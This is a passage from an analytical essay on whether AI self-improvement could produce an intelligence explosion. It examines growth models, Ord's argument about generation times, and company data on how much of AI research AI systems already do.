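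An exponent slightly above 1 takes a long time to matter. Gomez-Lievano and Fragkias (2024), in *The benefits and costs of agglomeration*, found that in American metropolitan areas in 2020, average wages were about 4 per cent higher in cities with twice the population. Total wages therefore rise as the 1.057 power of population. If a city's growth followed the same exponent and started at 2 per cent a year, it would take nearly 900 years to reach the singularity.

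It is also unclear whether city size causes the higher pay. People in a large city may learn from each other and find jobs that suit them. But productive people may prefer to move there, or a good harbour may have attracted both people and profitable firms. Gomez-Lievano and Fragkias add that chance can sometimes produce what looks like increasing returns.

Bettencourt's equation depends on size causing the extra output and on that output bringing in more people. Many people who move to a city come from elsewhere in the same country, so the city's loop draws on an outside input. If every city tried to grow faster this way, they would have to compete for residents.

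### Moving work to better firms

Markets can raise productivity even if no firm improves, because customers and workers move from worse firms to better ones. The size of this effect varies widely between industries. The economists Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that new shops replacing less productive ones accounted for nearly all the growth of labour productivity in American retailing during the 1990s. In manufacturing, they estimated that the opening and closing of plants accounted for about a quarter of productivity growth between 1977 and 1987.

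A market can improve itself this way, but the gains soon end if firms don't also improve. Suppose half the workers in an industry are at firms that produce 100 units per worker and half are at firms that produce 150. The average is 125. If everyone moves to the better firms, productivity rises by 20 per cent, and it can rise further only if some firm finds a way to produce more than 150. The retail figures are so large because the new shops brought better methods.

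Reallocation could lead to acceleration if markets became faster at moving resources and the productive firms also did more of the useful research. The share of productivity growth that comes from reallocation doesn't measure either change. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that reallocation also complicates their figures for the whole economy, since some of the productivity growth they credit to ideas may come from resources moving to better uses.

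### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The growing difficulty of finding improvements is central to the philosopher David Thorstad's argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants that AI may reach roughly human intelligence, but thinks nobody has shown that it would then improve faster and faster until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

He gives five reasons for doubt. The hypothesis is extraordinary, so it needs unusually strong evidence. Good ideas become harder to find. A single bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. Improvement eventually runs into physical limits, as chip makers have found with heat and with transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. And large increases in computing power have led to much smaller increases in what computers can do.

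On the second point, he considers the reply that AI researchers would be better than human ones, and accepts that they would find it easier to master a large body of knowledge. But he argues that fishing out depends on the problems rather than on who works on them, because any sensible researcher makes the easier discoveries first. He says that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

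This argument holds for a fixed amount of research, but in the loop that worries people, the amount of research grows as the system improves. In chips, for example, the difficulty of each percentage gain rose 18-fold over 43 years, while density rose about three million-fold. A research workforce that had grown in proportion to density would have far more than offset the added difficulty. Thorstad himself notes that Roodman and others who defend the hypothesis already build diminishing research productivity into their models.

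So the outcome depends on whether β is greater than λ, not just on whether ideas get harder to find, and the evidence differs from one technology to another. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in studies of software and AI algorithms, growth also slows when the research workforce is fixed. This shows that β is above zero in AI research, but not whether it is above λ.

Thorstad's fifth reason depends on the choice of units. He cites research in which computing power grew exponentially while chess and Go ratings grew only linearly. But these ratings are roughly logarithmic. In chess, each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a linear rise in the rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Other examples, such as weather forecasting, don't have this problem. He also says that anyone who thinks intelligence rises in proportion to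 hardware must accept that computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which is a good reason to ask what such a number means before using it in a growth equation.

His answer to Chalmers's example of Turing is more convincing. Turing worked at the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so one large gain then can't show that gains would stay large through many rounds.

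Ord's partial answer on physical limits is that a model with a singularity can still describe a period of rapid growth well if those limits are many orders of magnitude above the starting point. Thorstad can reply that the limits may be lower than that, and that world population also once followed a curve with a singularity. He uses von Foerster's forecast to warn against extrapolating from a period of fast growth.

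Yudkowsky's main reply, made before Thorstad wrote, is that the historical record comes from people who could never improve their own brains. This is a fair objection to treating past values of β as a forecast, but it doesn't provide a better estimate or meet Thorstad's request for positive evidence. Thorstad goes too far in saying it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, because his evidence on research productivity is compatible with either outcome.

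### What acceleration would look like

The clearest sign that improvements in an industry are getting easier to find would be rising percentage growth with a constant amount of research. Bloom and colleagues found almost the reverse. Most of the technologies they studied needed far more research to improve at the same percentage rate or a slower one.

Drug development after 2007 is an exception, because approvals per unit of research more than doubled in seven years. The recovery would be evidence of a loop if the industry's own earlier drugs or research methods had caused it, but cheaper computing or a change in how regulators approve drugs would be an outside cause. A loop would also require research productivity to keep rising, not just settle at a higher level.

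For a city, researchers would need to follow the same workers as they move in and as the city grows. If size is the cause, these workers' pay should rise more than that of similar people elsewhere, and the city's productivity should grow by a larger percentage each decade without a larger inflow of people or money.

If people count as part of the system, the world economy in Kremer's record is a plausible case of a loop that sped itself up for thousands of years before it stopped. If population is an outside input, the test is harder, because output per person would have to grow at a rising percentage rate while the number of researchers stayed the same. No country in Kremer's data or Bloom and colleagues' data provides that test. An economy whose human research workforce had stopped growing, as might happen in countries with shrinking populations, would come closer. If its growth still sped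 up, and imported ideas and extra computing power couldn't explain it, the faster growth would have to come from better ways of finding improvements.

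## How long each round of improvement takes

In the growth equation, dA/dt = kA^p, every gain in capability immediately speeds up further improvement, but in practice there is a delay. A company has to finish training an AI model before the model can help with its successor, and a chip maker has to build a factory before anyone can use its chips to design better ones. The generation time is how long one round takes, from one version of the system to the next. Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, argues that generation time is pivotal in any intelligence explosion and that most models neglect it.

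### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the growth equation, any p above 1 gives both a rising percentage growth rate and a finite-time singularity. Ord shows that the two don't always go together. His counterexample, with a constant k added, is

dA/dt = kA log A

The percentage growth rate is now k log A, which rises without limit as A grows. Growth is therefore faster than exponential, but A remains finite at every date. If k is 0.1 a year and A starts at 2.72, A initially grows at 10 per cent a year. It increases about 600-fold in 20 years and nearly 200 million-fold in 30. With p at 1.5 and the same initial growth rate, A reaches infinity after 20 years.

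Ord tests for a singularity by adding up the time a system needs to pass through every level of capability. If its capability A grows at a rate f(A), a small step dA takes time dA/f(A), so the total is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. There is a singularity if this total is finite.

The test is easier to follow in terms of doublings. When p is 1.5, each doubling takes 71 per cent as long as the one before, so all the doublings together take only about 3.4 times as long as the first. When the growth rate is proportional to A log A, the doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. That series has no finite total, although its sum passes 10 only after more than 12,000 terms.

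Growth of this kind could occur if AI systems did the research, their number was proportional to A, and each became slightly more productive as it gained colleagues to learn from. But the continuous equation produces it only in a very narrow range of cases, because a p of 1.001 is enough for a singularity. The range is much wider if each round takes some time.

### Twelve months, six months, three months

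If the first round of improvement takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the rounds take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on. Even infinitely many rounds would take only 24 months in total.

If every round takes a year, only ten rounds fit into ten years, however large the gains. If A starts at 2 and every round squares it, A has 309 digits after ten rounds but is still finite. In Ord's model, a singularity therefore requires the time per round to shrink towards zero.

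The rounds also have to shorten fast enough for their total length to stay finite. If the machines in round n are n times as fast as the first ones, and the first round takes 12 months, the next rounds take 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months. Ten rounds then take about three years and a thousand take seven and a half, but the total grows without limit. The total stays finite in the speed explosion that Chalmers described, because each round takes half as long as the one before. Ord credits Moravec with finding that the speed needn't double every time. If the machines in round n are n² times as fast as the first ones, rounds that start at 12 months never total more than about 20 months.

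The condition on the gains is much weaker. Together they must raise A without limit, so they can get smaller as long as they don't shrink too quickly. Chalmers's sequence of 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on fails even if the rounds take no time, because it raises A by only about 21 per cent in total.

Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. The table adds a minimum generation time of one month to the halving example and assumes that every round improves A by 10 per cent.

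| Generation time | Rounds completed in 10 years | A after 10 years | Final growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 months | 10 | 2.6 times | 10% a year |
| Halves each round, but never below 1 month | 101 | About 15,000 times | 214% a year |
| Halves each round with no floor | Infinitely many by month 24 | The model has failed | Infinite |

With the floor, growth speeds up for less than two years and then becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Ord considers something like this plausible for AI. In that scenario, people and then machines shorten the rounds until they can't get any shorter. Fast exponential growth follows, and A finally levels off as it approaches some limit on what is possible.

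Growth can keep accelerating even if rounds have a minimum length. If the gains per round keep growing, as in the squaring example, the percentage growth rate keeps rising too. A minimum length does rule out a singularity. Since no real system becomes infinite, Ord's result is useful in practice because it directs attention to how short the rounds can get and how much each one adds.

### From seconds to decades

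Of the inputs to research, new researchers take the longest to produce, apart from a few kinds of equipment. A person needs at least 25 years from birth to finish a doctorate. An economy can add researchers faster than that by moving more people into research. Even so, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*), which is a doubling about every ten and a half years.

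Firms can change their methods much faster. In the Indian weaving trial, the consultants needed five months in each treated plant. That time covered only one set of changes, made with outside help, and a large company might need longer to reorganise.

Chip factories take two or three years to build. Semiconductor Digest, citing Exyte, a company that builds them, reports that the time from permitting and design to the start of production is 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe. It reports about 20 months for one very large factory in Taiwan, and Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* gives a Taiwanese average of 19 months. TrendForce cites a study of 635 factories built between 1990 and 2020, which took an average of 682 days from groundbreaking to production. The American average was 736 days, or about 24 months.

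The two American figures start at different points, so permits and design probably account for some of the 14-month difference. CSET's *No Permits No Fabs* quotes a White House report that called the permitting process slow and unpredictable but credited it with protecting communities and the environment. A country with slow permits can shorten this loop by changing its rules. But cutting it from 38 months to 20 makes it less than twice as fast, and the country can make that cut only once.

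Training a large AI model took about three months in early 2025, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Leading models came out about one or two years apart, because developers also had to find enough improvements to make a new model worthwhile. Developers were evidently willing to wait longer for a better model, even while AI was progressing quickly. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the industry, found that training runs had been getting about 1.4 times longer every year since 2020.

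The quickest round is a change to the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. Ord says a system can design a better scaffold in seconds.

| Loop | One round | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a successor to today's chip-printing machines | Decades | Research and a new supply chain |
| Raising and training researchers | At least 25 years | Childhood and education |
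| Building a chip factory | 20 to 38 months | Permits, construction and perhaps 2,000 machines to install |
| Producing a new leading AI model | 1 to 2 years in early 2025 | Research, then about 3 months of training |
| Changing how a weaving plant is run | 5 months | Studying the plant and changing its routines |
| Revising a scaffold | Seconds | Writing the new version |

A process made of several loops can't keep running at the speed of the fastest one. Ord expects an AI that keeps redesigning its own scaffold to run out of improvements quickly if the model inside stays the same. If the gains add up to 21 per cent, it makes little difference whether the system finds them in an afternoon or a month, because it then has to wait for a new model. In the long run, the generation time that matters is the time until the system again has something substantial to improve.

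### Software, chip technology and chip production

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought researcher Tom Davidson with Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops.

In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms, data and training methods, which produce better AI systems on the same chips. It is the fastest loop because nobody has to manufacture anything. Developers can use some improvements the same day, though others require a training run.

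In the chip technology loop, AI systems design better chips, and future AI systems run on them. A designer can test many ideas quickly in simulation, but a design speeds up the next round only after a factory has made the chips and a data centre has installed them. If the improvement needs a new manufacturing process, engineers also have to invent and build the equipment. Ord's example of a loop that takes decades is developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on today's chips.

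In the chip production loop, AI systems help make more chips, though not necessarily better ones, and those chips run more AI systems. The loop is slow because increasing output eventually requires more factories and more machines to equip them. Robots could shorten construction, but they have to be built first, and working with concrete and delicate equipment limits how fast construction can go.

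The fast software loop depends on the slower loops of making chips and building factories. A fixed stock of chips limits how far software improvements can go. More and better chips raise that limit, allowing many more rounds of software improvement. An AI company could therefore improve very quickly for a year or two and then slow to the pace of factory construction, unless its software had become good enough to speed up the factories as well.

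### Getting round the training run

In a paper for Forethought, Davidson argues that long training runs wouldn't stop software progress from accelerating. When researchers make training twice as efficient, they can train a better model in the same time, or an equally good one in half the time. They could use most of their efficiency gains to train better models and the rest to shorten training runs.

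He roughly estimates that, once AI systems do all the research, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. If researchers use one more doubling to halve the training time, the number rises from five to six, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. Retraining matters most in the most explosive scenarios. If one doubling is enough to double the pace, for example, the extra one raises the requirement to two.

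The estimate assumes that companies have already shortened their training runs by the time progress becomes very fast. Davidson also built a simple model in which the first run still takes 100 days. With one set of assumptions, capability reaches infinity after about 5 months if every improvement takes effect at once, and after about 16 months if the AI has to keep training. If the first run takes only 30 days, training roughly doubles the time instead of tripling it. In both versions, reaching infinity only makes sense if the generation time shrinks towards zero. Davidson calls the paper a rough research note.

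The trend Epoch AI measured doesn't fit the gradual shortening he assumes. Companies made their training runs longer, although better algorithms would have let them train an equally good model faster. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, at about nine months, because longer ones wouldn't be worthwhile. Faster progress would also give companies a reason to shorten their runs, since a model that takes nine months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished. So the trend reflects companies' choices, which might change once AI systems do the research.

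Another way to avoid the wait is to keep improving one model between training runs. Developers can give it better tools, train it further on particular tasks or make it cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues say this may be a way around long training runs, but that it is unclear how far it can go. These methods, like scaffolds, work on an already trained model, so their gains may run out too. If they don't, the 5-month figure is closer to the truth than the 16-month one.

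The delay could also make progress slower than Chan and colleagues forecast. They calculate that if AI systems did all the research and returns stayed near current central estimates, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76 per cent as long as the last, so the ninth takes about two weeks. If a training run still took three months, the existing model would have to find several doublings during a single run. It might manage this, because one round can contain more than one doubling, but it couldn't get better at research with each doubling, as the calculation assumes. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore such bottlenecks and that nobody has direct evidence of how much long training runs would slow progress.

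Ord stresses that none of this makes rapid improvement safe or manageable. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else about the curve, a company would make a decade's worth of progress every year. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion. It could still cause a great deal of disruption.

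### Why economies couldn't reach infinity

Ord's result explains why von Foerster's forecast of an infinite population in November 2026 could not have come true, even with unlimited food. Only two or three generations could be born between 1960 and 2026, and each person could have only a finite number of children. Kremer's long record of accelerating population growth is compatible with this, because people can have more children and more of them can survive while the length of a generation stays about the same.

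Replacing human researchers with AI systems could cut the time an economy needs to produce a new generation of researchers from 25 years to a year or less. That would be a far larger change than any improvement in schools or immigration. It could bring a long period of acceleration, which would end when the rounds reached their new minimum length unless the gains per round kept growing. Factories, power stations and rules would still take years to replace, so growth in the rest of the economy could lag well behind.

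Ordinary firms can complete rounds of improvement quickly, but their gains do not compound. A weaving company that reorganised itself every five months would complete 24 rounds in ten years. If each round raised productivity by 17 per cent, as the first did in India within a year, the company would end up 43 times as productive. The treated plants in India had time for many more rounds before the researchers returned, but no such cycle followed, because they lacked a supply of further gains and a reliable way of keeping the ones they had.

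### Measuring the rounds

A big advantage of measuring generation time rather than capability is that time has agreed units, while people disagree about how to put intelligence on a scale. Ord proposes that leading AI companies report how long their rounds of improvement take, especially for the first, most expensive stage of training and for later training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Chan and colleagues similarly want companies to report how much training runs and experiments delay progress.

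A useful record of each round would run from the day one system starts work on its successor to the day the successor takes over that work. Release dates are a poor substitute, because a company can sell several slightly different versions of one model in a year, or use a new model internally for months before releasing it. The record should also include how much each round improved the next round of research. Otherwise, a company could appear to speed up by splitting the same improvement into smaller steps.

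A chip maker could record the time from the first permit application to full production, and whether a new factory's chips helped to design the next factory. An ordinary firm could record how long it takes to find a problem, test a change and adopt it everywhere. In each case, the generation time is shrinking if complete rounds keep getting shorter without their gains getting smaller. If the slowest step takes the same time in every round, it will eventually limit how short a round can get.

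Doubling times can't replace these records, because they can fall while rounds stay the same length. If capability grows tenfold in one yearly round and a thousandfold in the next, its doubling time falls from about 3.6 months to 1.2. Rising growth rates don't necessarily lead to a singularity either. In Ord's example, capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If that pattern continued for a year, capability would rise about 310-fold, but it would stay finite however long the pattern lasted.

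Even good records may not show where a process is heading. Suppose one company's first five rounds take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, while another's take 12, 5.6, 3.6, 2.6 and 2. The first company's times follow 12/n, in months for round n, which has no singularity, while the second's follow 12/n^1.1, which has one after about ten and a half years. A single late delivery of chips would hide the difference. Outsiders could learn more by finding out which step in the round is hardest to shorten, and whether anyone has found a way to do without it.

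## AI companies as the test case

An AI company is a collective system whose product can do part of the work of improving it. Its researchers and AI agents look for better algorithms, training data and methods. The company uses what they find to train a new model, and copies of that model then join the search. The new model also brings in money from customers and investors, and the company spends much of it on more chips and staff. A weaving plant has only the financial half of this loop, because better cloth brings in money but doesn't help anyone manage the plant.

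Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much of the search is now done by AI. Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

### How much of the work AI does

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, its coding agent. The figure covers lines of finished code Anthropic can trace to Claude. Company leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more when including scripts and experimental code.

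The share of code lines written by AI is a poor measure of speed. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them, but that doesn't mean Claude shortened the development of the next model by four years.

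In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI finds a problem, develops and tests a solution and puts it into use without people. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, but none was at level 5.

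IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorting them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model then assigned the levels. Anthropic therefore used Claude to grade Claude's contribution, and a systematic bias in the grading could shift the whole index.

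Even an accurate share would leave it uncertain how much Claude speeds up research. If the tasks Claude leads made up 26 per cent of research time and then took no time, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger because Claude also speeds up tasks it doesn't lead, or smaller because people still have to supervise the tasks it does lead.

OpenAI uses a milestone instead of a share. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, it said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's claim is about what the system can do, so we can't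 compare it with Anthropic's 26 per cent, which is about how Anthropic actually works.

### Running experiments and choosing them

Claude is much better at carrying out experiments than at deciding which ones are worth doing. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These multiples don't carry over to real training runs, because the starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, but the gap between the model and a person on the same task is still very large.

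In another test, Anthropic gave a group of agents the open AI safety problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. It scored each method by the share of a performance gap the method closed. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

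Anthropic also tested models' judgement, using 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than the researcher's 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. In another 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. A model that replaced the researcher would face both kinds of moment, so the 64 per cent figure alone doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's staff.

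Agents may also run out of ideas sooner than people do. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent increase in speed. If research on full-sized models works the same way, buying more agent time will help much less than the early results suggest.

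Anthropic's employees have meanwhile become the bottleneck in other parts of the process. They can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and they have more ideas and prototypes than they can pursue.

### How much faster research goes

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

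METR has also criticised Anthropic for relying on a smaller survey. In a risk report, Anthropic argued that its Opus 4.6 model couldn't easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based this mainly on the answers of 16 staff members. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, which a test of whether AI can replace a researcher would miss.

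Making researchers four times as productive wouldn't make AI progress four times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate and guesses that researchers working five times as fast would be enough.

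If every percentage gain in researchers' output has the same effect on progress, these estimates imply very different speed-ups from a fourfold gain. If doubling the pace of progress takes a fortyfold gain, a fourfold gain speeds it up by about 30 per cent; if it takes a fivefold gain, by about 80 per cent. So if Redwood's guess and the staff's answers were both right, the pace should nearly have doubled already, but Anthropic saw no such speed-up. Either the fourfold figure is too high or research depends less on people's output than Redwood thinks.

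### A threshold of 15 per cent

A one-off speed-up isn't self-sustaining acceleration. For that, each improvement in the model has to speed up research enough to make up for the growing difficulty of the next one, without additional staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much is enough. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks, and their condition comes to

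r × u × s > 1

Here r is the returns to research effort, u is the proportional gain in research productivity from a one-point rise in the index, and s is how strongly the index responds to more efficient software.

They get s from how models' scores rise with the computing power used to train them. The index rises by about 7 points each time computing power triples, and they assume that tripling software efficiency has the same effect. This makes s about 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm.

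The estimate of r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so r is about 1. The condition then requires u to be above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

An improvement of roughly 15 per cent in software efficiency raises the index by about one point. If that point also makes research 15 per cent more productive, research effort grows as fast as software efficiency. With r equal to 1, this is just enough to keep software improving at a constant percentage rate. If research productivity rises by more than that, software improves at an increasing rate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

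Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at 9 per cent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any gain from AI. If researchers have become four times as productive since then, their productivity has risen by about 9 per cent per point, compounded over 16 points. To average 15 per cent per point, they would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

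The fourfold gain is the weakest number in the calculation. It comes from the survey about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are counted up to a different model. It also describes people's output on their own tasks, which is only one input to research. If the true gain were twofold, the figure per point would fall to 4 per cent.

But an average can also hide a recent rise. If productivity rose only 1.4-fold over the first 8 points and reached four times its original level by the end of the next 8, the later gain would be 14 per cent per point, very close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

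They also suggest estimating u from spending. They estimate that one more point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more AI agents. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes on running AI agents gives u. For u to be 9 per cent, that share would have to be between about 30 and 60 per cent. No company has published its share, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal coding agents' share of its research computing had grown 100-fold in six months, but if that share started out tiny, it may still be small. If the share of spending is low, either 9 per cent is too high or the estimate of 15 to 30 per cent, which comes from a 2023 study, is out of date.

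The value of r matters as much as that of u. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Estimates of software progress also range widely, from 2.5-fold a year for one stage of training at the largest scale to tenfold a year for the whole process. The table shows how the threshold changes. In the rows based on software progress, research effort still triples every year.

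| Basis for r | r | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.8 | 18% |
| Software efficiency grows threefold a year | 1 | 15% |
| Ho and Whitfill's lowest central estimate | 1.2 | 13% |
| Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate | 1.9 | 8% |
| Software efficiency grows tenfold a year | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last two rows, a gain of 9 per cent would be enough. The conclusion that AI is below the threshold therefore depends on r being near 1 or on the true gain being smaller than 9 per cent. The second seems likely, for the reasons above, but the margin is smaller than a comparison of 9 with 15 suggests. The rows also aren't fully comparable, because Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting people who publish papers, while Cunningham and colleagues include computing power.

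### If AI did all the research

Chan and colleagues ask what would happen once AI systems did all the research. Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who have inside knowledge of their companies and a stake in them.

Chan and colleagues first estimate how large an artificial workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that takes a person up to a day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ, though Chan and colleagues allow that the estimate could be ten times too high or too low. It assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would stop using this computing power to serve customers.

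Large numbers of agents don't guarantee fast progress. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any moment in August 2026. They must have outnumbered the company's researchers, but unlike the workforce that Chan and colleagues describe, they can't yet do everything a researcher does.

With such a workforce, r determines whether progress accelerates. Using the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, Chan and colleagues forecast a tenfold speed-up within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

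The estimates of r are very uncertain. The 90 per cent ranges for the three areas are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of them include values below 1, which would mean that progress slows down even if every researcher is automated.

In Jones's equation, λ is normally at most 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The averages behind the forecast are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Researchers may help each other that much, but the estimate may also include the effect of more chips. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, β falls to 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, progress does not accelerate.

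(Ord also uses the letter r, but for the growth exponent, 1 + λ − β. With Chan and colleagues' averages, both quantities happen to equal 1.39. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.4, theirs is 2 and Ord's is 1.4.)

Chan and colleagues give several reasons why the true r might be lower or higher than estimated. Computing power grew rapidly during the period the data cover, so some gains that look like better software may have come from more chips, which would make the estimates too high. But the estimates could be too low, because they mostly leave out improvements made after a model's main training and don't allow for the possibility that a cleverer researcher can do things that no number of ordinary ones could. It is also unclear how to count software improvements that make models more capable instead of cheaper to run.

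### Whether chips hold it back

AI researchers still need chips to test their ideas. In 2024, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's computing for research and development went on experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. Whether chips become a bottleneck depends on how large the experiments need to be, which Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied in a 2025 paper.

Suppose a company's chips can run 1,000 experiments a year, and its researchers then make training twice as efficient. If they can learn what they need from test models as capable as the old ones, each experiment uses half as much computing and the company can run 2,000. But if the test models have to become more capable along with the company's main model, each experiment uses as much computing as before, and the company can still run only 1,000, however many AI researchers it has.

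According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone couldn't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in this way. Nobody knows whether they do. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and better methods of prediction might let them do more with the same chips. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily companies can replace computing with labour, using changes in the relative prices of the two. The paper they co-wrote with Cunningham and others calls those findings inconclusive.

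Some improvements also work well only with a lot of computing. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives much larger gains in large training runs than in small ones. If a company's supply of chips stopped growing, many of its new algorithms might be of little use. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because companies kept making their runs larger, and that with a fixed supply of chips they would have had a reason to look for different ones.

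### The record so far

If AI were already accelerating its own progress strongly, its capability should be rising faster every year. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI believes its index began a faster trend in early 2024. Coding agents can't have caused that change, since Claude was still writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code a year later. Epoch AI has more recently estimated that the index is rising by a fairly steady 14 or 15 points a year.

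Todd thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. He notes that a recent jump in performance on long tasks might come from an unusually large increase in training compute, which companies couldn't sustain. The technology writer Ramez Naam reviews much the same evidence in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) and interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. This is consistent with agents being excellent at well-defined problems but much weaker at the rest of a researcher's job.

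The loop could still be getting stronger. A gain of 9 per cent per point would speed up research without making acceleration self-sustaining, and growth in staff and chips could easily hide the effect. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out, partly because the public evidence consists of patchy information that companies choose to release.

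Researchers who work on these systems don't agree either. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to it through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

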